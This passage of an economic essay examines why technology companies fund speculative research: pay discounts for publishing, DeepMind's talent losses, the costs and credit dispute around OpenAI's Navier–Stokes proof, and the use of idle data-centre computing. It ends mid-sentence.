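A scientist's reason for wanting to publish also affects how long the pay discount lasts. *The Price of Silence* points out that people who publish to improve their prospects may later ask for more money or leave, since publications show other employers how good they are. In one study that Rotolo and colleagues describe, biopharmaceutical employees who published more received larger bonuses and more resources, so a firm may return some of what it saved.

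Scientists also accept lower pay for attractions other than publication. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20 per cent less than their peers at established firms. People who joined start-ups highly valued autonomy and working on cutting-edge technology. A large company might be able to offer both in product work, without paying for speculative science.

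### What a 20 per cent discount would buy

Suppose a company employs 100 researchers who could each earn 500,000 dollars a year at a firm that forbids publishing. If they accept 20 per cent less in return for being free to publish, the company saves 10 million dollars a year.

If a third of the researchers don't care about publishing, that third will want the full 500,000, and the saving falls to about 6.7 million. The company could replace them with people who do care, but it would then be choosing staff for their interest in publishing as well as their skill.

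The next cost is time. With all 100 researchers on the lower salary, the payroll is 40 million dollars. If they spend a fifth of their time on speculative science, that time costs 8 million, which leaves 2 million of the saving to pay for computers and equipment. At a quarter of their time, the salary saving has gone. For any discount, the break-even share of time is:

discount ÷ (1 − discount)

If researchers accept 10 per cent less pay, the saving covers about 11 per cent of their time at the lower rate. A 30 per cent pay discount covers about 43 per cent. Any other benefit from the research would allow the company to spend more on it.

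Even if publishing took up no working time, leaking findings to rivals could cancel the saving. If publishing carried a 1 per cent chance each year of giving rivals a finding that cost the company 1 billion dollars in profits, the expected loss would be 10 million dollars a year. The probability is invented, but the company in the example would have to believe the risk was smaller for publishing to save it money.

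If the fifth premise is false, and researchers would accept the same cut in pay to publish papers on the company's products, funding speculative science doesn't reduce salaries any further. But speculative science is safer to publish than product research, so a company could reasonably fund some of it to give its researchers something to publish, as long as the time they spend on it costs less than the company saves on their salaries.

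### Promotion by publication in drug companies

Drug companies provide some of the best evidence for the third premise, that researchers who publish also do work the firm can use. In *Measuring Competence?*, Henderson and Cockburn (1994) studied individual research programmes at ten large drug companies and used interviews to rate how far each company made scientific papers an explicit test for promotion. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, they measured productivity by important patents and used the publication rating as a sign of how freely information flowed in and out of the firm. They predicted that companies with more of this flow would be better at discovering drugs, and the results strongly supported the prediction.

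Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, explain why promoting people for papers might help. Until the late 1970s, companies found most drugs by screening. For example, they might inject hundreds of compounds into rats with high blood pressure to see whether any lowered it. Then publicly funded biology began to reveal the causes of many diseases, and chemists could look for a compound that acted on a particular protein. Squibb used this approach to make captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, in 1977.

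A company that wanted to work this way needed scientists who could keep up with university biology. Promoting scientists for publishing gave them a reason to keep up, since their papers had to satisfy expert reviewers. The policy also helped persuade good scientists to join, because it suggested that the company would go on supporting research, and it led university scientists to treat the company's scientists as colleagues.

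The benefit depended on conditions outside the company. Cockburn and colleagues report little sign that these practices raised productivity much before the late 1970s, but substantial gains afterwards for companies that used them. Some competitors were still slow to follow, and companies' publishing levels in 1980 still distinguished them more than ten years later. A research culture seems to take a long time to build, so a company has reason to be careful about dismantling one.

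These studies cannot isolate the effect of publishing, because companies that adopted science-driven discovery also hired different people and reorganised their research teams. Scientists promoted only for their publications might also neglect work on drugs. In related work, Cockburn and colleagues found signs that companies that rewarded basic research more strongly also rewarded applied research more strongly.

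The drug scientists mostly published on biology that their employers hoped to turn into medicines. Their success supports the third premise, but it is weak evidence that a software company would gain from employing people who publish on protein structure.

### Apple's change of policy

Business Insider reported that Apple had traditionally kept its research secret, while Google and Facebook let employees publish in many fields. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told a leading AI conference in Barcelona that Apple would start publishing its research. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes", according to Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016).

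Secrecy was a disadvantage in recruiting. One person quoted on the decision by SiliconANGLE (2016) said that if you hire people and forbid them to discuss their work, "you basically ruin their career". Researchers also thought the ban had deprived Apple of access to wider advances in the field, and that this was one reason its voice assistant, Siri, had lost ground to Google's and Amazon's. Apple therefore had a reason besides hiring to change its policy.

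Apple published its first AI paper on 22 December, within weeks of the announcement. The paper described a way to train image-recognition software with computer-generated pictures, according to the University of Maryland's *Apple Publishes Artificial Intelligence Paper for the First Time Ever*, which celebrated the lead author as a former student. Apple's researchers must have done most of the work before the announcement, so the new policy first changed what Apple disclosed. The work was also useful to a company that makes cameras and phones, so publishing it did not necessarily mean that Apple was moving towards speculative science.

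The effect on hiring is much harder to establish. Salakhutdinov joined in October, before the announcement, though he may have known it was coming. Counting later recruits would not establish the effect either, because AI teams were growing across the industry. A better test would compare the offers Apple made before and after December 2016 to see whether candidates who also had offers from Google or Facebook became more likely to choose Apple at the same pay.

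The decision to allow publishing is some evidence that it helps the company, because managers with a strong habit of secrecy accepted the risk of leaks and presumably expected a benefit in return. But they may have been wrong, and managers may still be free to hold back any particular paper under a policy that allows publishing.

### Fewer hires for every departure at Google DeepMind

Apple had become more open, but Google DeepMind later became more restrictive, and by 2026 it was having more trouble keeping its lead in hiring. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that sells such data. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff.

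In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two. The table compares DeepMind with three rivals, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The rivals' ratios are for 2025, and the growth rates are annual averages since 2022.

| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth in these staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past year |
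|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12 in 2023, 2 in 2026 | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 | – | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 25% |

DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, although the company was still growing. This was the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major AI laboratory in any region. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most from it.

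Both measures depend heavily on how fast laboratories are growing. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers and lose five in a year. One doubles in size, so it hires 105 people, or 21 for each departure. The other grows by 5 per cent, so it hires ten, or two for each departure. The first laboratory's ratio is about ten times higher, even though researchers are equally likely to leave either one. Similarly, if DeepMind once made 49 of 100 hires in a region and later made 60 of 323, its share would fall from 49 to 18.6 per cent even though it was hiring more people.

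Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models, because specialists in these and related systems made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners. DeepMind may still have gained specialists overall. If it hired two people for every one who left throughout the year, it lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures.

Zeki has a commercial interest in striking findings about a famous laboratory, and public profiles can be incomplete or out of date. The fall from 12 to 2 is probably real despite these problems, but small differences between companies are less reliable.

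In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer and a leader of Google's work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By August, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold's second version had left DeepMind.

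Google's shares fell by as much as 7 per cent on the Monday after the June announcements, according to *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026). Hassabis replied that DeepMind had by far the broadest group of researchers of any laboratory and won its "fair share of the top talent". Albergotti thought the market had overreacted, arguing that the next advances are more likely to come from brilliant young graduates than from executives who made discoveries years ago. In August, however, another four senior researchers left to found a company, among them Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years.

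### Whether the publication rules were to blame

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive. At least one researcher left because of the rules. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become so much harder over several years that he could no longer do his most important work effectively.

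Google also directed more of DeepMind's work towards products after the 2023 merger with Google Brain. In the year to that November, 16 former DeepMind employees started companies, compared with seven the year before, according to *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023). One researcher left because he doubted that fundamental projects would survive the change. Sid Jayakumar, another former employee, said that people with an academic outlook felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". Some founders simply thought they could move faster outside a large company.

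The turn to products probably also led to the stricter publication rules, because a company has more reason to protect techniques it sells. This makes it very hard to tell from timing which of the two caused researchers to leave. Carlini's account suggests that approval was already becoming harder before newspapers reported the new rules in April 2025, so the rules may have contributed even to the early departures.

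Money is at least as good an explanation. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that rivals were making large cash offers, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public, morale was falling, and people were frustrated with Google's place in the AI race. Nolan's summary of their reasons does not mention publication rules. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* also cites the coming share sales, along with access to computers, a company's chances of leading the field and trust in its managers. Google had earlier paid more than 2 billion dollars to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, and he still left.

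Higher pay alone could outweigh a moderate preference for publishing. An investor told Smith in 2023 that recruiters were promising DeepMind researchers $700,000 or $800,000. If a DeepMind researcher earned $500,000 and valued the freedom to publish at $100,000, a $750,000 offer from a company without that freedom would still leave her $150,000 better off. She could therefore have left even if DeepMind had kept its old publication rules.

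DeepMind lost ground in language models, where its publication rules were strictest but rivals were also competing hardest, and gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science. This pattern fits several explanations. To separate them, someone would have to compare researchers in the same field with similar outside offers, and see whether those whose papers DeepMind had blocked were more likely to leave.

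If researchers left mainly because DeepMind turned to products, the case weakens the argument for publishing but strengthens the argument for funding speculative science. Some researchers evidently joined DeepMind for open-ended work and became less willing to stay when there was less of it. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", a former engineer told Nolan. This does not show that Google should have paid to keep them. Jayakumar said that he would have been more worried if DeepMind had continued to put blue-sky research first, and a laboratory that wants to build products may prefer to recruit people who want to do the same.

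### What the laboratories gaining staff publish

Researchers who left mainly to publish would be expected to choose more open employers, but Zeki's figures do not show whether they did, because it counted people and not papers. Anthropic, the most common destination, is open about only some subjects. Carlini wrote that it publishes research on safety, which it thinks should not be a competitive advantage, but not its work on training the best models or designing products. He also admitted that he had received some special treatment and that other recruits might not get the same assurances.

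Anthropic could offer more freedom than DeepMind to someone in AI security. A researcher who wanted to publish a better way to train a language model would have less reason to move to Anthropic. Carlini briefly considered a university post, which would have been more open, but thought he could have more influence at a company training large models. His research on the weaknesses of these models was also close to Anthropic's products, so the company could let him publish it without funding speculative science.

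## Research reputation, and famous problems as demonstrations

Nicholas Carlini could judge Anthropic's research because he works in the same field, but most investors, customers and government officials can't. They have to infer how capable a company is from evidence such as its products, accounts and announced scientific results. If an impressive result persuades them to invest, buy or award a contract, the company earns an indirect return on top of any help with hiring.

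### What outsiders can learn from a result

Economists use "signal" for a visible action that reveals a hidden quality. Michael Spence explained the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, and a degree teaches nothing useful for the job. Employers may still pay graduates more if able people find studying easier, because able people will then take the degree and others won't. If everyone found studying equally easy, everyone would take the degree, and employers would learn nothing from it about who was able.

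For a company attempting a hard scientific problem, the condition is:

able firm's chance of success × gain from looking able > cost of trying > weak firm's chance of success × the same gain

Suppose looking able is worth 20 million dollars to a firm, and an attempt at a famous problem costs 6 million. An able firm with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected benefit of 12 million before costs, so it tries. A weak firm with a 5 per cent chance has an expected benefit of only 1 million, so it doesn't. An investor who sees a firm solve the problem can reasonably conclude that the firm is able.

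If the cost of an attempt falls to 2,000 dollars, the weak firm has reason to try too. It can attempt 200 problems for 400,000 dollars, solve about ten and announce only those. An able firm would need about 17 attempts to solve ten. Outsiders who see ten solutions can't tell the two firms apart unless they know how many problems each tried.

Mathematical demonstrations have an advantage over those in most sciences because researchers can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A weak firm therefore can't pass off a wrong proof as correct. But the check doesn't show how much the proof cost, how far people guided the work, or whether the same system would do a customer's job well.

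Reputation can help pay for speculative science only if:

1. outsiders have no easier way to judge the firm's ability;
2. weaker firms could not produce similar results as cheaply or as often;
3. people who are impressed go on to invest, buy or award contracts;
4. research on the firm's own products would not impress them as much for the same money;
5. the firm does not lose more trust in getting the result than it gains from having it.

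The accounting software company's number theorists do badly on the first condition, because customers can try the software for a month before buying it. A striking theorem might still get the company into the newspapers. If equivalent advertising would cost 100,000 dollars, the company can credit the group with that amount, which leaves 2.5 million dollars of the group's cost to justify in other ways.

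### Publications and market value

If investors value a scientific reputation, companies that publish more should be worth more on the stock market. In *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value* (2016), Markus Simeth and Michele Cincera found such a link among publicly traded American high-technology firms, even after accounting for research spending and the number and quality of each firm's patents.

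The link between companies' scientific publications and their market value may have weakened over time. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that the market value associated with companies' publications fell between 1980 and 2006, while the value associated with patents held steady.

At least some of the link between a company's papers and its value probably comes from the company using the science, not just from reputation. In Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's study, manufacturers were worth more when their own patents cited their papers, but less when rivals' patents did. If papers raised a company's value only by improving its reputation, it should matter little whose patents cited them.

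A company's value may also affect how much research it publishes, because a company that is already worth more can afford more scientists. A promising technology can also raise the share price while giving the company's scientists more to write about. Comparing this year's papers with next year's share price doesn't rule out these explanations, because investors may bid up the shares before the papers appear.

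Even if publishing raises a company's value, it may do so by helping it hire people or learn from outside science. A study of reputation alone would have to look at something narrower, such as how share prices move in the hours after an unexpected result. That method wouldn't work for OpenAI's best-known mathematical result, because the company's shares weren't publicly traded when it announced the result.

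### The Navier–Stokes effort

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which proves that such a "blowup" can happen.

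Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the solution has no immediate practical use and that no real fluid moves infinitely fast. The $1 million prize was therefore the only obvious income from the finding, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim it.

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the unsolved ones and a few other important questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too", Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

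The researchers divided the work among agents, which are copies of a model that could message each other, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can blow up.

About 100 agents first solved a related problem, proving in roughly 50 hours that blowup can occur in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

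The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

The effort also drew heavily on human mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which behaves well by itself. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid, and the combined force was too irregular to meet the prize's terms. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's agents appeared to have overcome this by finding a similar construction with a smooth force. The official problem statement has versions that allow such a force, but Joseph Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), wrote that the proof's apparent eligibility for the prize rests on a controversial loophole.

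### What the effort cost

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". The successful effort produced about 130 billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, that output would sell for $3.9 million.

The price may be too low. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million tokens.

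| Price per million output tokens | Navier–Stokes alone (130 billion) | All problems attempted (300 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dollars | 3.9 million | 9 million |
| 50 dollars | 6.5 million | 15 million |

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the two figures at 6 to 10 million and 15 to 20 million. A selling price includes profit, so the computing may have cost OpenAI less, although an unreleased model could also be more expensive to run than a public one. The right-hand column is the better guide to whether the effort was worth the money, because OpenAI could not have known beforehand which problem it would solve.

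The million-dollar prize would have covered only about a quarter of even the lowest cost in the table. OpenAI needed at least 2.9 million dollars of other benefits to break even, or 3.9 million once it decided not to claim the prize.

### Testing, advertising or advancing mathematics

A company might attempt a famous problem to find out what its model can do, to impress people, or to contribute to mathematics. Each purpose would lead it to make different choices.

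| Decision | To test a model | To advertise it | To advance mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | A varied set, fixed in advance | Famous ones | Those that experts expect to produce new ideas |
| Failures | Count them | Leave them out | Describe any that teach something |
| Timing | Whenever the model is ready | Before a rival's announcement | When the explanation is clear |
| Write-up | Enough to check the answer | A short, striking announcement | A readable paper that credits earlier work |
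| Outside experts | Ask them to check the results | Ask them for praise | Work with those who know the problem |

OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in the summer of 2026, that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. A company can't learn much from questions that its models already answer correctly, and published answers can end up in training data. Unsolved problems avoid both difficulties.

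The Navier–Stokes effort was a poorly controlled test of the model. Staff moved agents towards the most promising problem, passed ideas between groups and switched to a newer version partway through. These were sensible ways to get a solution, but they make it hard to say how much of the success came from the model. OpenAI could also have learned what it needed without publishing anything.

The timing of OpenAI's work on the proof suggests advertising. The company began after hearing about a rival and briefed reporters three days after the agents found the proof. In the same week, it released GPT-6 Astra and drew attention to that model's results on old mathematical problems, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". Such a report can also serve the public, since governments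 deciding how to regulate AI need to know how fast it is improving. They would learn more if companies reported their failures as carefully as their successes.

The contribution to mathematics was real but hard to use at first. OpenAI freely shared the proof and the Lean version, and few mathematicians doubted that it was correct. But the manuscript was 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI himself, told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems, expects deeper insight into the equations to help engineers model turbulence and the lift on aircraft. Those benefits would come from understanding the method, so a company that stops at a correct answer can get most of the publicity while leaving much of the useful work to others.

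Advertising best explains OpenAI's choices, with testing as a second purpose. The testing makes this a weaker example of speculative science, because OpenAI sells general models and testing how well they reason is partly product development, even if nobody would buy the theorem itself.

Mathematics is also useful to such companies for training models. A computer can check a Lean proof automatically, so a company can generate huge numbers of problems and use the checked answers to improve a model. In Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, called solved problems clever marketing but thought the companies were mainly interested in this training. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some companies chose mathematics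 because it is "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". If he is right, spending on mathematics improves a model that the company can sell for many other purposes.

### When solutions become cheap

Other mathematical demonstrations in 2026 cost far less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

| Demonstration | Reported use of computing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finds cryptographic weaknesses, July | 100,000 dollars of tokens |
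| OpenAI makes progress on ten old problems, summer | About 2,000 dollars, either each or in total |
| OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes, September | "Millions of dollars" |
| OpenAI releases 372 results, October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, on average |

It is unclear whether the summer figure covers one problem or all ten. Willison, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), took it to mean less than 2,000 dollars per problem. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes wording that puts the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" at roughly 2,000 dollars, which could cover all ten. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. Outsiders need that number to judge whether a firm is capable or made many attempts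 and announced the lucky results.

In October, OpenAI published more of this information in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*: the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. At three hours each, the 372 results used the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

A cheap solution is in one respect better evidence of a model's ability than an expensive one, because an outsider might suspect that a less capable model could have solved Navier–Stokes if somebody had paid for enough agents. That suspicion is much less plausible when a model solves an open problem in three hours, and hundreds of such solutions make luck an unlikely explanation, provided the company also reports its failures. Customers also want to know about low cost, because few could afford 10,000 agents.

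Cheap solutions are poor evidence that one company is ahead of its rivals. Google and Anthropic have also announced mathematical advances with AI. Once several companies can do the same thing, each announcement shows that another company has reached a certain standard, but not which company is best. To stand out, a company must then attempt something harder and more expensive, and its rivals have the same incentive. Each may end up spending more without improving its relative position.

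A demonstration also loses its value as a signal when the company releases the model, because customers can then test it on their own work. OpenAI said in October that it was working towards releasing the model behind the new results. While the model was unreleased, investors and customers had to judge it by demonstrations. The reputational benefit of any one theorem may therefore last only a few months, unless people come to trust the company's announcements in general.

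### Mathematicians' objections

Mathematicians had objected to this kind of demonstration before the Navier–Stokes result. A working group that grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June, with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. Alper and colleagues complained that companies announce results in press releases, "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They called it misleading to judge how well commercial products reason in general by success at particular mathematical tasks. They also feared that problems would get attention because AI can solve them, regardless of how important experts think they are.

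Google DeepMind's AlphaProof illustrates the first complaint. The company announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. In the meantime, the company could benefit from the announcement while outsiders had no full account of how the system worked.

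Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a statement. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems. They argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because a person could hardly solve one without learning something new. Mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the ideas and teaching them to students. If companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, they stop being a sign of understanding, and mathematicians may lose the chance or the motivation to develop the ideas.

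Henry Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even people who only want useful answers depend on understanding, because without it they cannot work out what they need to know.

More than 7,000 people had signed the medallists' statement within a week. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, replied in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priority. He did not want to call either attitude wrong, but he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others but had never paid him.

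Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. Some accepted proofs already fill thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, pointed out that mathematicians had chosen the famous problems, offered money for solutions and never ruled out computers. He also noted that they had celebrated when Grigori Perelman, a recluse who worked alone, solved another Millennium problem. Gans is right that companies were responding to a target mathematicians had set. His comparison with Perelman is weaker, because the medallists were worried about the number and speed of new solutions. Perelman solved one problem in 2002, while OpenAI released hundreds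 of results within a month of the Navier–Stokes proof.

If the medallists are right, the harm falls mostly on students and researchers outside the companies. It affects a company's profits only if those people, or others who sympathise with them, change how they deal with the company.

### The dispute over credit

Two of the people best placed to do that were mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster had worked for most of a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using both companies' models. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and within a week they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. They announced it late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster later told NPR that OpenAI's haste had forced them to publish papers they were not happy with.

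Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's approach and then used it on the larger problem. The two had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or could read them. According to his account, quoted by Willison, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer when he asked again about training.

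OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said its model had solved the Euler problem with a completely different method. But its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

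Both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI copied the other team. But the rumour was still useful, because a company that hears a hard problem has just become solvable knows that an attempt is more likely to succeed, even if it learns nothing about the method.

The two sides also disagreed about authorship. According to Willison's summary, Buckmaster said that OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to have him write a paper about its result, but would not include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI said it had offered the two a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, because it believed they too had solved Navier–Stokes. It now acknowledges that they were first to prove blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. Leaving out a competitor's employee is much easier to justify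 if a paper is meant to show that one company is ahead than if it is meant to record who contributed to the mathematics.

### OpenAI's changes in practice

On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI to help it review and share new results. The members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results, which was one of the medallists' main concerns.

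OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice for the October release. It put the papers in a public repository with rules for revising and citing them, and supplied Lean versions of many proofs. It also promised to improve its explanations and citations, and to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

These changes respond to several complaints about credit and readability. They also make OpenAI's results more convincing as signals, because outsiders can now see how many problems it tried and roughly how much computing it used. But they don't slow the pace, and publishing hundreds of results at once gives mathematicians even more to absorb. OpenAI would pay for some of that work through the promised workshops, though it had not said how much it would spend.

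### Reputation gained and trust lost

The result gave OpenAI recognition that ordinary advertising can't buy. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics, and news outlets around the world reported it. But OpenAI was already famous, and it had demonstrated its models' mathematical ability that summer for no more than about 20,000 dollars. So only the additional effect on investors and customers should be weighed against the millions it spent in September.

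Even a tiny rise in a company's market value could justify funding the research. If a company is worth 500 billion dollars and a result raises that by a hundredth of 1 per cent, its owners gain 50 million dollars. A change this small is hard to measure, though, so managers can claim it with little risk of being contradicted. Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, argued in Silicon Reckoner that technology companies would keep disrupting mathematics as long as this raised their market value.

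The loss of trust is also hard to measure, but it affects the company's ordinary business. Axios asked whether scientists can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished discoveries when the company may compete with them. A drug company or a bank might ask the same question about its secrets. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default and lets people with personal accounts opt out, which should reassure some customers. But if a company sells 1 billion dollars of services a year to customers with confidential work, losing 1 per cent of that business for a year would reduce its sales by 10 million dollars, which is more than the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at either price in the table.

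Mathematicians are a small share of OpenAI's customers, but the company needs them to explain why its results matter. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but most investors can't tell whether the theorem is important. When OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, it released comments from nine distinguished mathematicians alongside the proof. Tao appeared in one of its promotional videos a few months before September. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, he called that video "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that companies were racing to build powerful AI regardless of its value to society (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026).

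Much of this loss was probably avoidable. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem but did not have a checked proof of the full Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI could therefore have accepted Alpöge as a co-author, or waited for the pair to finish their papers, and still published the more famous result first. When it began, however, OpenAI did not know how far the pair had got, and it feared that they had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A company that values a result mainly as evidence of its lead over competitors has a strong reason to hurry, even when a few weeks' delay would do mathematics no harm.

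## Using spare computing capacity for science

The estimates of what OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem value its computing at the price customers pay. That is a fair measure if OpenAI could have sold the computing to someone else, but the effort cost much less if the machines would otherwise have been idle. Economists call the value of a resource's best alternative use its opportunity cost. A company with large data centres can argue that this cost is close to zero for some scientific work.

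### Why data centres have idle computers

People mostly use search engines and social networks while they are awake, and companies send each request to a nearby data centre so that the answer comes back quickly. *Science in the Cloud* (Hellerstein, Kohlhoff and Konerding, 2012) explained that Google's computers were therefore less busy at night, local time. Use also varied with the day of the week and the season.

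A company has to own enough machines for its busiest hour. Suppose a service needs 100,000 processor cores at its evening peak but only 60,000 on average. (A core is the part of a chip that carries out one stream of instructions.) That leaves an average of 40,000 cores spare, or 960,000 core-hours a day.

Companies also keep machines in reserve for breakdowns. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (Tang, 2025) reports that a fault in one switchboard can cut off 10,000 to 20,000 servers at Meta, which owns Facebook. Facebook engineers said at @Scale, a series of technical conferences, that the company's spare machines could stand idle for hours or days. They were describing Optimus, a system for lending these machines to other work.

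A busy server may have idle parts too. *Coach* (2025), a study of cloud platforms, distinguishes capacity that no customer has reserved from capacity that a customer has reserved but isn't using. Some unreserved capacity is "stranded". For example, a server with almost no free memory may have several free cores that only a very small job can use.

### Fitting science into the gaps

A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It runs low-priority jobs on idle machines and stops those jobs when more important work needs the machines. A stopped job returns to the queue and later restarts, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress. Alibaba Cloud's *Use idle resources in DLC jobs* advises customers to add checkpoints before they train AI models this way, because the service can end their jobs at any time.

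This arrangement suits research that splits into many short, independent calculations. A chemist who tests a million possible drugs against a protein can lose one test without affecting the others. The arrangement is much worse for training a large AI model, in which thousands of chips exchange results after every small step. If the scheduler takes a few chips away, the rest may have to stop.

Suppose the scheduler has a 2 per cent chance of reclaiming any given machine in any given hour, independently of the others.

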